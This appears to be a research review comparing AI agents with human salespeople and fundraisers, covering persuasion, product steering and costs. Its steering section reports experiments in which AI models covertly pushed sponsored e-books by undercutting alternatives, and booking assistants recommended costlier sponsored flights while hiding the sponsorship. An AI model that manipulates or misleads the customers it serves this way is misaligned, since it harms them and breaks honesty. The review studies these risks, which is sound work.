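None of the comparisons with real customers shows an AI agent clearly outselling competent salespeople. An AI agent won by a large margin only against inexperienced workers, in calls where customers didn't know they were talking to a machine. We have no trial with real customers that compares a modern AI agent with a company's best salespeople. The least certain entries are the 20% in the third row, which comes from combining two published figures, and the rough equality of skill in the fourth, which assumes that similar people chatted with Javo and with the staff.

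| Setting | Human comparator | Did customers know it was AI? | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan renewal calls, Luo and colleagues | Proficient salespeople | No | Purchase rate | About equal |
| Loan renewal calls, Luo and colleagues | Inexperienced salespeople | No | Purchase rate | AI four times as high |
| Loan renewal calls, Luo and colleagues | Inexperienced salespeople | Yes, from the start | Purchase rate | AI about 20% lower |
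| Chat on 20 websites, Tannenbaum | Ordinary chat staff | Yes | Conversion rate among people who chatted | AI 0.5% higher (−5.0% to +6.0%) |
| Debt collection calls, Choi and colleagues | Ordinary callers | Probably, from the voice | Money collected after four days | AI 24% lower |
| Debt collection calls, Choi and colleagues | Ordinary callers | Probably, from the voice | Money collected after a year, with people taking over from the AI | About 1% lower when AI called first |
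| Staged telesales calls, Kaewtawee and colleagues | Telesales agents | Raters weren't told | Ratings of call quality | AI similar on routine parts, slightly lower with the hardest customer |
| Simulated sales in Chinese, Su and colleagues | People with at least one year of experience | Simulated customer | Score out of 10 | Best AI 6.74, people 6.33 |
| Simulated sales in English, Tannenbaum | People with at least five years of experience | Simulated customer | Score out of 10 | Javo 7.01, people 6.88 |

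## How far can an AI agent steer which product people choose?

Most trials of AI agents measure whether people buy anything, not whether the agent steers them toward a particular product. In experiments, AI agents have been far better at steering than at creating new sales, although people didn't care much about most of the choices.

### Five ways to promote an e-book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive from a catalog of about 5,500 popular titles with an average price of $7.40. For each person, a computer randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw to be marked as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

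About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top of the results. In the other four, people chatted with an AI agent that looked up five books at a time and ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The neutral agent showed the sponsored book first but used its original description. The persuading agent had instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books. The labeled agent had the same goal, but the researchers warned people about it and put a "Sponsored" label on the books. The covert agent had instructions to hide what it was doing.

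| Version | Chose a sponsored book | 95% interval | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 18.3% to 26.5% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 22.5% to 31.2% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chat | 61.2% | 56.4% to 65.9% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chat with warning and labels | 55.5% | 50.6% to 60.4% | 35.1% |
| Covert persuading chat | 40.7% | 35.9% to 45.5% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

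Chatting alone made little difference, since the gap between search and neutral chat could easily be due to chance. But instructing the AI to persuade added 34 percentage points. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they steered people, so a company probably wouldn't need a particular model to get this effect.

The researchers tested the first three versions in January 2026 and the last two in February, so comparisons between the two batches involve people who signed up a few weeks apart. This probably matters little, because all the participants came from the same recruitment site and passed the same screening.

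### Why steering is easier than selling

With neutral chat as the comparison, the persuading agent's persuasion rate is:

> persuasion rate = (0.612 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) = 0.47

Of the people who wouldn't otherwise have chosen a sponsored book, the persuading agent moved about 47% to choose one. The rate is 39% for the labeled version and 19% for the covert one. (Salvi and colleagues use "persuasion rate" differently, to mean the share who chose a sponsored book.)

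By comparison, the retail platform's chatbot that Fang and colleagues tested had a persuasion rate of 1.4%. The e-book agents weren't necessarily more skillful. Participants in the e-book experiment had to choose a book but didn't pay for it, so switching titles cost them nothing. The platform's shoppers had to spend their own money and were free to buy nothing.

The e-book experiment also included a small test of whether people wanted the book they had chosen. They could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the version, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that chat would make people more likely to keep their books, but it didn't. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can redirect choices, but not that it can get people to buy more.

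Salvi and colleagues also conclude that the agents really convinced people, because participants stood by steered choices as often as unsteered ones. The data only weakly support this. About two-thirds of participants gave up their book for a dollar, so most didn't much want the book they had picked. The test could also have missed a fair amount of disappointment. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 6.6 percentage points. The persuading agent redirected about a third of its group. If those people had kept their books only half as often as everyone else, the share of the group that kept their books would have fallen by about 6 points, which is within that margin.

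The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuading versions, by 3.2 points after neutral chat, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points after search. Only about 35% had kept their book before being told, so a 5-point drop means roughly one in seven of them changed their mind. If everyone who changed their mind after the persuading chat had picked a sponsored book, the share is closer to a quarter of those who had kept a sponsored book.

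Some of them may have given up a book they still wanted because they were annoyed at the manipulation. But the fall was just as large in the labeled version, where people had known about the promotion all along. They apparently learned something from the full explanation of what the agent had been doing that they hadn't learned from the labels.

The researchers ended up paying people the price of their book in cash because of a logistical problem. This shouldn't have affected the results, because the problem only became known after everyone had chosen. One of the three researchers had a grant from eBay for work on AI shopping, but eBay didn't fund the experiment.

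### Did people notice?

Only 22% of people who talked to the persuading agent, and 15% of those who talked to the covert one, said they noticed any bias. Those who noticed were usually right about which books the agent had promoted. An absorbing conversation may make the seller's motive easier to overlook, as with human salespeople.

These figures depend a lot on how researchers ask the question. In the labeled version, the detection score was only 35%, even though the screen had shown which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the agent's advice. If so, some people who reported no bias knew which books were sponsored.

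In an earlier experiment, people were much more aware of the steering. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in Britain discuss two Haruki Murakami novels with an agent based on GPT-4, then say which they would buy. The agent had secret instructions to favor one novel, and about 61% of people realized that it was trying to influence them. But unlike most shoppers, they had been told that the agent served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and they could win £2 for answering questions about the steering correctly.

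Noticing the steering didn't protect people much. Reversing its direction changed the choices of about 36% of participants, and the effect was still significant among those who had noticed. The experiment had no neutral agent for comparison, but if people would otherwise have split evenly between the novels, and the agent was equally effective in both directions, it shifted choices by 18 percentage points each way. That is a persuasion rate of 18/50, or 36%, not far from the results with e-books two years later. But nobody received the book they chose, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what people would do in a shop.

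In the e-book experiment, the warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1 point. They may therefore have had no effect, or may have removed up to about a third of the agent's influence, but they are very unlikely to have removed most of it.

### Underselling the alternatives

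To find out how the agents steered people, Salvi and colleagues had three AI models label the tactics in about 1,200 conversations. They counted a tactic only when all three models agreed, and the labels closely matched human coders' labels on a sample. They then compared how the agent described sponsored books and other books in the same conversation.

The persuading agent rarely lied outright, but it praised sponsored books in glowing terms nearly every time, much more often than it did other books. It was also 65 percentage points more likely to tie sponsored books to the reader's tastes. It was 55 points more likely to add warnings or caveats to the other books, and 42 points more likely to describe them flatly without giving a reason to read them. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

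The researchers also calculated how much more an agent had used each tactic in the sponsored books' favor, and estimated how well that difference predicted whether the person chose a sponsored book. Compared with equal treatment, adding caveats only to the other books was associated with a 21-point increase in sponsored choices. Describing only the other books flatly was associated with a 19-point increase, and tying only the sponsored books to the reader's tastes with a 12-point increase. The two strongest predictors were ways of making the alternatives look worse. Glowing praise didn't predict success, but this may be because agents used it in nearly every conversation, which left hardly any without it for comparison.

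These estimates are only correlations, because the researchers randomized the agent's instructions but not its tactics, which the agent chose in response to each conversation. Suppose one reader asks for "anything good" and another names a favorite author. The agent might find it easier to talk down alternatives with the first reader, who would have been easier to steer anyway. A better test would randomly forbid some agents to add caveats and measure how much less they steered people.

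Comparing the covert agent with the labeled one provides a partial check, because assignment between them was random. The covert agent described the other books much more fully, appealed less often to the reader's tastes, and steered fewer people. This fits the idea that underselling the other books matters, but several tactics changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

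An agent could also steer people through its questions, before it describes any product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines this with simulated shoppers. An agent meant to sell a stain-resistant sofa could ask whether the customer has children or pets and never ask about comfort. Even if the customer answers honestly and the recommendation fits the answers, it may be the wrong sofa for someone who cares most about comfort. This would be hard to detect from the recommendation alone, since the part of the software that makes it doesn't need any information about sponsorship. The test involved no human buyers, so we don't know how well this works on people.

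### Spending more on a T-shirt

Choosing the sponsored e-books didn't cost people more. Shops usually have more to gain by steering people toward expensive products, and Zac and Gal (2025) tested this kind of steering with real purchases in *The price of advice*. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary online search, while others got help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products.

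People spent more with all three chatbots than with search. The steering version raised spending the most, by just over €1 on average, according to an article by Zac and Gal in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The products people chose had about the same Amazon ratings in every group, so there is no sign that they got something better for the extra money.

The article gives no margin of error for the extra euro, but the margin is probably large because each group had only about 66 people. For example, if the standard deviation of spending was €3, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about €1. Amazon ratings are also a crude measure of quality. Buyers may judge a €14 shirt more strictly than a €9 one, so shirts with equal ratings could still differ in quality.

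Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to the products people saw. Amazon's search tends to favor bestsellers, while the chatbots tended to suggest well-known brands, which often cost more. This would explain why ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini increased spending without being told to. The steering version also used slightly warmer language and told one shopper that a better black T-shirt might save money in the long run.

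Trust doesn't seem to explain the effect. People who used the chatbots reported trusting them less than the other group trusted search, and they found the task harder. The chatbots could still have influenced them because a chatbot shows only a few products, which makes it hard to choose a cheaper shirt that isn't among them.

Everyone had a budget for one item, so the experiment measures a shift to more expensive clothing, not people buying more of it. By contrast, the retail platform's chatbot raised the number of buyers but not the average amount they spent.

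### Can human advisers steer people as well?

Salvi and colleagues didn't test human booksellers, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a person would have steered readers just as well. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) make a more direct comparison in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, where an AI chatbot and human advisers were given the same task. People in an online experiment set up a savings plan and chose between two index funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value.

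For someone paying in 100 units at a time, fund A leaves 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units before any growth, while fund B leaves 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, so fund B is better whatever the index does. For payments below about 67 units, fund A is always better. Unlike the other experiments, this one offers a choice with a right answer that doesn't depend on taste.

Each adviser promoted one of the two funds, chosen at random. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor picked that fund. The table combines the two versions of the chatbot, and the persuasion rates are calculated from the published shares.

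| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Persuasion rate | Chose the worse fund when the adviser promoted it | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | | 36.3% | |
| Ordinary people | 80.1% | 45% | 51.2% | 23% |
| Professional financial advisers | 82.2% | 51% | 61.6% | 40% |
| AI chatbot | 88.6% | 69% | 65.2% | 45% |

The chatbot was better than ordinary people at steering investors towards both good and bad choices. The direction of the advice was random, so the most reliable measure of influence is how far reversing it changed what investors chose. Reversing it moved choices by 54 percentage points for the chatbot, 44 for the professionals and 31 for ordinary people. The chatbot's 10-point lead over the professionals is much less certain than its lead over ordinary people and could be due to chance, because the professionals advised only 200 investors.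 The experiment also tested each kind of adviser on different days, so the groups of investors may have differed.

The professionals were people on a recruitment site who said they were financial advisers, and they were typing to strangers who most often sent only one message. An adviser in a bank could ask about a customer's plans, watch their reactions and draw on having known them for years. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can steer people's choices by text better than an untrained person can, but only weak evidence about professional salespeople.

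Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was. The chatbot's conversations scored higher, and this accounted for much of its lead over the human advisers. But the chatbot was itself based on GPT-5 mini, and the model may rate its own style of writing more highly. The result also explains little, because we would already expect more persuasive conversations to persuade more people.

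In one version, investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank could gain from their choice. This chatbot steered them just as well as the neutral version did. But investors didn't learn which fund would benefit the bank, so they couldn't know which advice to discount.

The chatbot also steered people who seemed to be choosing well. Among those who should have picked fund B, 88% picked it without advice, but only 48% did when the chatbot promoted fund A. Greubel and colleagues see this as a sign that financial literacy may not be enough to protect people. But without advice, most of the people who should have picked fund A also picked fund B, probably because its percentage fee was lower. Many of the people who chose correctly may therefore have been following a rule of thumb, and an adviser who talks confidently about fees could easily make them doubt it.

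### What chatbots do with a hint from the company

In these experiments, researchers mostly told the agent outright to steer people. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with a gentler instruction. Each model acted as a booking assistant whose instructions suggested favoring certain airlines that paid the company a commission. A simulated customer then asked it to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

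Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Two rewordings of the hint made no significant difference. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also among the five models in the e-book experiment, where they steered people about as well as the other three. A model that often ignores a hint may still follow a direct instruction. But in the flight tests, promoting the sponsored option also meant recommending a flight that was clearly worse for the customer, which wasn't true of the sponsored books.

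Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the customer's wealth, and fitted this equation to each model's recommendations:

> log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − higher price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × higher price

Here α is the model's general leaning toward the sponsored flight, β is its sensitivity to the customer's cost, and γ is its sensitivity to the company's commission. Most models leaned strongly toward the sponsored flight. They usually recommended it less when the extra cost was large compared with the customer's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. A human salesperson, by contrast, has more reason to push a product that pays a 20% commission than one that pays 1%. However, if a model recommends the sponsored flight almost every time, its recommendations can't vary much with either cost or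 commission.

In another test, the customer asked for a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times. But when the models brought up a sponsored flight, they didn't mention the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight, left out the sponsorship 98% of the time.

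Most models recommended the expensive flight less often when instructed to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. Newer models may behave differently. A company that wants an honest assistant would need to test the model it plans to use.

Customers may have a simple defense. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test with ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and added short requests that a customer could make. The most effective request, which was for a table, cut sponsored recommendations to about a fiftieth of their usual rate in the open-source models and to zero in the OpenAI models. A table shows prices side by side and gives every option the same space, which leaves less room to undersell any of them. But people who don't suspect steering have no particular reason to ask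 for one.

The flight tests used only simulated customers, so they measured what models recommend, not what people buy. A model that recommends the expensive flight 83% of the time would sell it far less often than that if most travelers compared the prices themselves.

### Expensive products and repeat customers

The main weakness of this evidence is that the choices mattered little, so people had little reason to check the advice. Most people in the e-book experiment preferred a dollar to their book, and the choice between novels was hypothetical. In the savings experiment, picking the worse fund cost someone who invested the maximum only about 6 pence on average, given the fees and the index's expected growth.

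Someone buying a car or a mortgage is more likely to look elsewhere before deciding. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to search the web for information about the books, which removed the easiest way to check what the agent said. This suggests that an agent would steer a smaller share of people buying something expensive. But expensive products are often harder to judge, and the seller has more to gain from steering. In studies reviewed by Greubel and colleagues, insurance agents working for commission recommended policies that were strictly worse than others on offer, so human salespeople steer buyers of expensive products too. A similar study of AI agents would need to record real purchases of something expensive and what each buyer would have chosen without the agent.

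Each experiment also covered only one choice. A shop that steers customers toward poor products may lose them later, and a small sign of this is that some readers gave up their books after learning about the promotion. But customers can only punish steering they discover. Someone who overpays for a flight may see a cheaper fare the next day, while someone who enjoys a sponsored novel will probably never know which book a neutral agent would have suggested. The need for repeat business may therefore limit steering toward overpriced products more than steering between products that cost the same.

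## Do AI agents beat professional fundraisers at getting people to give money?

Charity fundraisers don't sell anything, but their job is close to selling because they have a few minutes to persuade a stranger to part with money. Fundraising is also one of the few jobs where researchers have randomly assigned people to talk to either an AI or a paid professional and measured the results in real money. The AI increased donations about three times as much as the professionals did. No AI agent has had such a large lead over competent salespeople, so it matters how much of this lead would carry over to a shop.

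### A £1 bonus and ten minutes of typing

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising firm. The researchers chose Save the Children as the charity to give the canvassers the best chance, because the firm's team had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, about £36.50 per donor. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers compared them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which they instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

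People from an online recruitment site chatted by text with either the AI or a canvasser, usually for about ten minutes, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. On average, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the control group, and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3p more, which is 14.7p more than the canvasser group.

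These figures come from the paper's November 2026 version. The June version had 17.2p for the AI and 6.4p for the canvassers, a gap of 10.8p. Almost all of the change is in the AI's figure, and the reason for it isn't clear. A new estimate for the control group would have moved both figures by the same amount, so that probably isn't the cause. The new gap is still inside the June version's 95% interval (6.4p to 15.1p), and the AI clearly outperforms the canvassers in both versions.

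The ratio of the AI's effect to the canvassers' effect is less certain than the difference between them. In the June version, the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from zero to 12.8p, so the AI could have been anywhere from less than twice to many times as effective.

To compare this result with sales, we need to know whether the AI found more donors or got more from each one. In the June version, it persuaded about six more people in every hundred to give something than the canvassers did, and its donors gave 12.9p more on average. If a typical donor gave about 50p, the extra donors would account for only about 3p of the 10.8p gap, and bigger gifts would account for the rest. A donor can easily give 60p instead of 40p, but a shopper buying a particular kettle pays the marked price unless the seller can interest them in a more expensive one. So the six extra donors per hundred are a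 better guide to conversion rates than the 10.8p gap.

About four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations, so there is no sign that one conversation turned people into regular donors.

Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, although its instructions covered only one of them. The biggest difference was in helping people make a concrete plan to give. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. But people in a generous mood may rate everything more kindly, so these ratings can't show which technique led people to give.

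### How AI won the policy debates

The same paper offers an explanation for AI's advantage, based on experiments with policy arguments rather than fundraising. People rated how much they agreed with a proposal, such as raising Britain's state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with a person or an AI trying to change their mind.

AI shifted opinions more than every group of humans did. Its lead was 8.2 points over ordinary online workers, 5.6 over the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers, and 4.6 over elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, after allowing for chance, none of 275 human persuaders did better than the AI's average.

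The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much speed and length mattered, the researchers made some of the AI agents wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 51 words. They also brought back 43 of the debaters for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practice against the AI, see which of their old conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point in them.

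Coaching improved the debaters' results by one point, which could easily be due to chance. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points at full speed, but it tied with them when limited to human speed and length (the interval ran from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better).

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive mainly because it supplies more information. Slowing the AI down cut its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and groups that made more claims generally shifted opinions more. People also said they learned less from the slowed AI and found its arguments weaker, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

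However, the number of facts can't fully explain the results. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies an increase from roughly three to fewer than five. The slowed AI made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters, so each of their claims must have been more persuasive, or something else they said must have helped. The test also changed speed and length together, so it's unclear which mattered more.

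### Would the lead survive in speech?

Typing was a handicap for the canvassers, who normally talk to people. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute. People speak at roughly 150, so a speaker could say nearly 240 words in 95 seconds. An AI would need about two minutes to say its 294 words aloud, and a listener can't skim. Speech would therefore let both sides deliver about the same amount of information. If AI led because it could deliver more, most of its lead should disappear in spoken conversations.

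Speaking would also let people hear the canvassers and, in person, see them. It is unclear how much this would help. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and another in which skilled listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But neither study tested the effect of having to say no to someone in person, which is what makes a doorstep appeal so hard to refuse.

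The best evidence from real calls is Choi and colleagues' debt collection experiment, in which AI did substantially worse than people. But the lender's AI was much cruder than a modern voice agent. A trial comparing a modern voice agent with human canvassers on the phone would be far more informative than either the debt collection experiment or the donation experiments done by text.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

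Even if AI keeps its lead in debates, the lead may not carry over to what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address and agreed to get updates from the organization behind the petition.

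Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Its effect on donations was smaller. In the first experiment, people gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus to the organization. In the second, the share who directed a 25p donation to it rose by 6.1 points. One reason may be that the AI had instructions to get signatures, so any donations were a by-product. Signing also requires no money, only a little time and putting up with some unwanted email.

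The first experiment tested 15 combinations of AI model and instructions. The combinations that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Both correlations are very imprecise because there are so few data points. Their rough 95% intervals are −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so a moderate link is possible.

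Comparing strategies directly gives more convincing evidence. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue had nearly three times as much effect on opinions as other instructions, but no more effect on signing. In the second, the same strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI choose freely among all the techniques. Even the worst strategy worked fairly well, so the choice of technique mattered less for signing than for opinions.

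The two effects also occurred mainly in different people. The AI changed opinions mainly among those who hadn't supported the petition, but it got extra signatures mainly from those who already had. Selling probably works similarly. A seller can convince a skeptic that a mattress is good without making a sale, or get a keen customer to order today without changing their opinion. A study that measures only opinions would record the skeptic's change of mind but not the keen customer's order.

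We therefore can't use the size of AI's lead over debaters in changing opinions to estimate its lead in sales. AI may still come out ahead, since it beat the canvassers both in the debates and at raising money, but perhaps for a different reason. If facts about an issue do little to make people act, then AI's ability to supply so many of them may not explain why it raised more money, and slowing it down might reduce its lead less in fundraising than in a debate. Nobody slowed it down in the donation experiment, so we don't know.

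### Convincing advice that changed nothing

People can also find an AI convincing without acting on what it says. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before answering, some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant in the same way, and some didn't discuss it at all.

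Participants found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human adviser's and rated the AI as more trustworthy. But they pledged £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 with no advice. These differences in pledges could all be due to chance. The published test results imply an interval from about £8 less to £3 more for pledges after AI advice than after human advice. Since £3 is 3% of the prize, this result is hard to reconcile with an AI lead as large as the one in the Save the Children experiment, which was 14.7% of the bonus.

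The likely explanation is that neither the AI nor the human advisers were trying to raise money. The AI affirmed what people wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how to split the prize, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. AI's advantage in fundraising therefore seems to depend on someone giving it the goal of raising money, as a shop would give its sales agent the goal of selling.

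### Written appeals

AI also has a small advantage over people when it can't hold a conversation or write longer messages than they do. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed 1,300 Americans social media posts of up to 280 characters for six cancer charities. People wrote half of the posts and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Each reader had a 10-cent bonus to keep or divide among the charities.

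| Human writers | Share of bonus per AI post | Share of bonus per human post |
|---|---|---|
| 16 students with training in behavioral science | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| 164 members of the public, competing for $10 prizes | 13.3% | 10.5% |

None of these writers were professional fundraisers, so the experiments don't show that AI would beat a charity's own copywriters. The six posts also competed for the same ten cents, so a gain for one charity could be a loss for another. The experiments show that AI-written posts attracted a larger share of the money, but not that they led people to give more overall.

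The researchers also tried tailoring posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion. Tailoring had no clear benefit in the first experiment, but in the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%. People found a post less persuasive than a generic one when the AI had tailored it to a different kind of reader.

We expect AI to do better in conversation than in a post. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that two OpenAI models shifted opinions 41% and 52% more in a conversation than with a 200-word message. But human persuaders may also do better in conversation, and the study measured opinions, not donations, so this result alone can't explain why AI's lead was so much larger in the Save the Children chats.

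Telling people that an appeal comes from an AI doesn't necessarily stop them giving. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes experiments in which people read a story about someone in need, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human fundraiser. In the first experiment, readers had 100 tokens to keep or give. They gave the AI 69.8 when it told the story in the first person and 44.8 when it used the third person. They gave the human fundraiser 50.2 for the first-person version and 74.7 for the third-person one. The difference between the AI's higher figure and the human's is small enough to be chance, so in this experiment matching the style to the fundraiser mattered far more than whether the fundraiser was an AI.

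### From a donation to a purchase

Some of the differences between the Save the Children experiment and a shop would probably shrink AI's lead. The clearest is that the canvassers had to type, which salespeople on the phone or a shop floor don't have to do. In an online chat, AI would compete with staff who type for a living and may have prepared replies to common questions. They should fall less far behind than the canvassers did, and in Tannenbaum's trial on 100 websites, such staff sold about as much per conversation as the AI.

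Paying participants probably also favored the AI. They earned about £12 an hour, so they had a reason to read a long message to the end, while a shopper on a phone can ignore it or leave. If the AI's advantage depends partly on writing more, impatient readers would hurt its results more than those of a person who writes 50 words at a time. Payment also makes both sellers look more effective than they would be in practice, because most customers never start a conversation.

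The participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. An AI that has to disclose that it's an AI could lose some of its lead, as the loan-selling bot did, although the labeled appeals suggest this doesn't always happen.

Other limits make the AI's lead uncertain without making it likely to be smaller. One is that the sums were tiny. Giving away 20p is easy whoever asks, and both AI and human sellers might lose most of their influence when the purchase is a £900 sofa. In the first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the bonus from 50p to £4. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, the AI raised donations by 12p, or about 4% of the average bonus, close to the 4.9% across all bonuses. The effect therefore seems to grow roughly in line with the money available, but the experiment didn't test bonuses above £4. Expensive purchases might even favor AI, if buyers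 want more information before making them.

The participants had also only just received the money, and people may give away a bonus more easily than their wages. This would raise the donations that both the AI and the canvassers collected, so the measured gap in pence could be too large even if the ratio is right.

It is also unclear whether a good cause helps AI or human sellers more. Donors can't easily check what their gift achieved, while someone who buys a sofa finds out whether it is comfortable, so an agent that exaggerates is a bigger risk for a shop than for a charity. But readers of the labeled appeals suspected human fundraisers of more manipulative intent than AI ones, even when the words were identical. If shoppers feel the same way about a salesperson on commission, AI would have an advantage that doesn't depend on typing speed. However, the shop profits whether a person or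 an AI makes the sale, and shoppers may come to see its AI as just another salesperson.

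## Does AI multiply sales influence through skill, or through cost and reach?

AI agents that chat with real shoppers have so far sold about as well as ordinary staff, not three times as well. But an agent that only matches a person can still change far more purchases if it is cheap enough to talk to far more people. A simple model separates the two effects:

> people moved = people reached × share who engage × change in purchase probability

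Here, a person is "moved" if they buy something because of the seller.

Human salespeople can reach only as many people as their working hours allow, while an AI agent can greet every visitor to a website at any time of day, with more computing as the only added cost to the company.

Most people don't engage with either kind of seller. In the medicine-delivery study by Shin and colleagues, 15% to 17% of patients answered the phone. In Tannenbaum's trial on 100 websites, 5.8% of visitors chatted with a human seller and 8.1% with Javo, the AI seller, although the two figures cover different sets of sites.

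Skill matters most in the last factor. On the retail platform that Fang and colleagues studied, human staff and the chatbot each raised the purchase rate by about 1.3 or 1.4 percentage points. Skill and cost also overlap, because AI's advantage in the typed debates run by Hackenburg and colleagues seems to come from writing more, and faster.

The three factors also affect each other. People who would chat with a machine but not with a person may be harder to persuade than those who would chat with a person, and each additional conversation may have less effect, as the second salesperson did in the drinks study.

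### What $10,000 buys

Tannenbaum put the cost of a conversation at $3.40 for human staff and $0.06 for Javo. The table shows how many conversations a shop could pay for at those prices. It assumes that every conversation raises the chance of a purchase by 1.3 percentage points, whether the seller is a person or Javo.

| Situation | Human conversations | AI conversations | Extra buyers, human | Extra buyers, AI | Ratio |
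|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for each, unlimited customers | 2,941 | 166,667 | 38 | 2,167 | 57 |
| The same, but AI costs $0.60 | 2,941 | 16,667 | 38 | 217 | 5.7 |
| $10,000 for each, 100,000 visitors | 2,941 | 8,070 | 38 | 105 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 visitors and enough staff for everyone willing to chat | 5,800 | 8,070 | 75 | 105 | 1.4 |

In the first row, AI persuades 57 times as many people as human salespeople do, with no advantage in skill. It would still persuade more people if each of its conversations were only a tenth as persuasive as a human one.

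The second row is probably closer to what a shop would pay. The $3.40 covers the full cost of employing someone, while the $0.06 leaves out the supplier's profit and the cost of setting up the agent and dealing with its mistakes.

In the third row, the AI runs out of people to talk to after spending $484. The result would be the same if the AI were ten times as expensive, because the bill would still be under $5,000. If the shop spent $19,720 on staff, they could talk to all 5,800 visitors willing to chat with a person. The AI's remaining lead would then come only from the higher share of visitors who chat with it, and a modest shortfall in skill could cancel that lead. A 24% shortfall, like the one in the debt collection experiment, would reduce the ratio from 1.4 to about 1.06.

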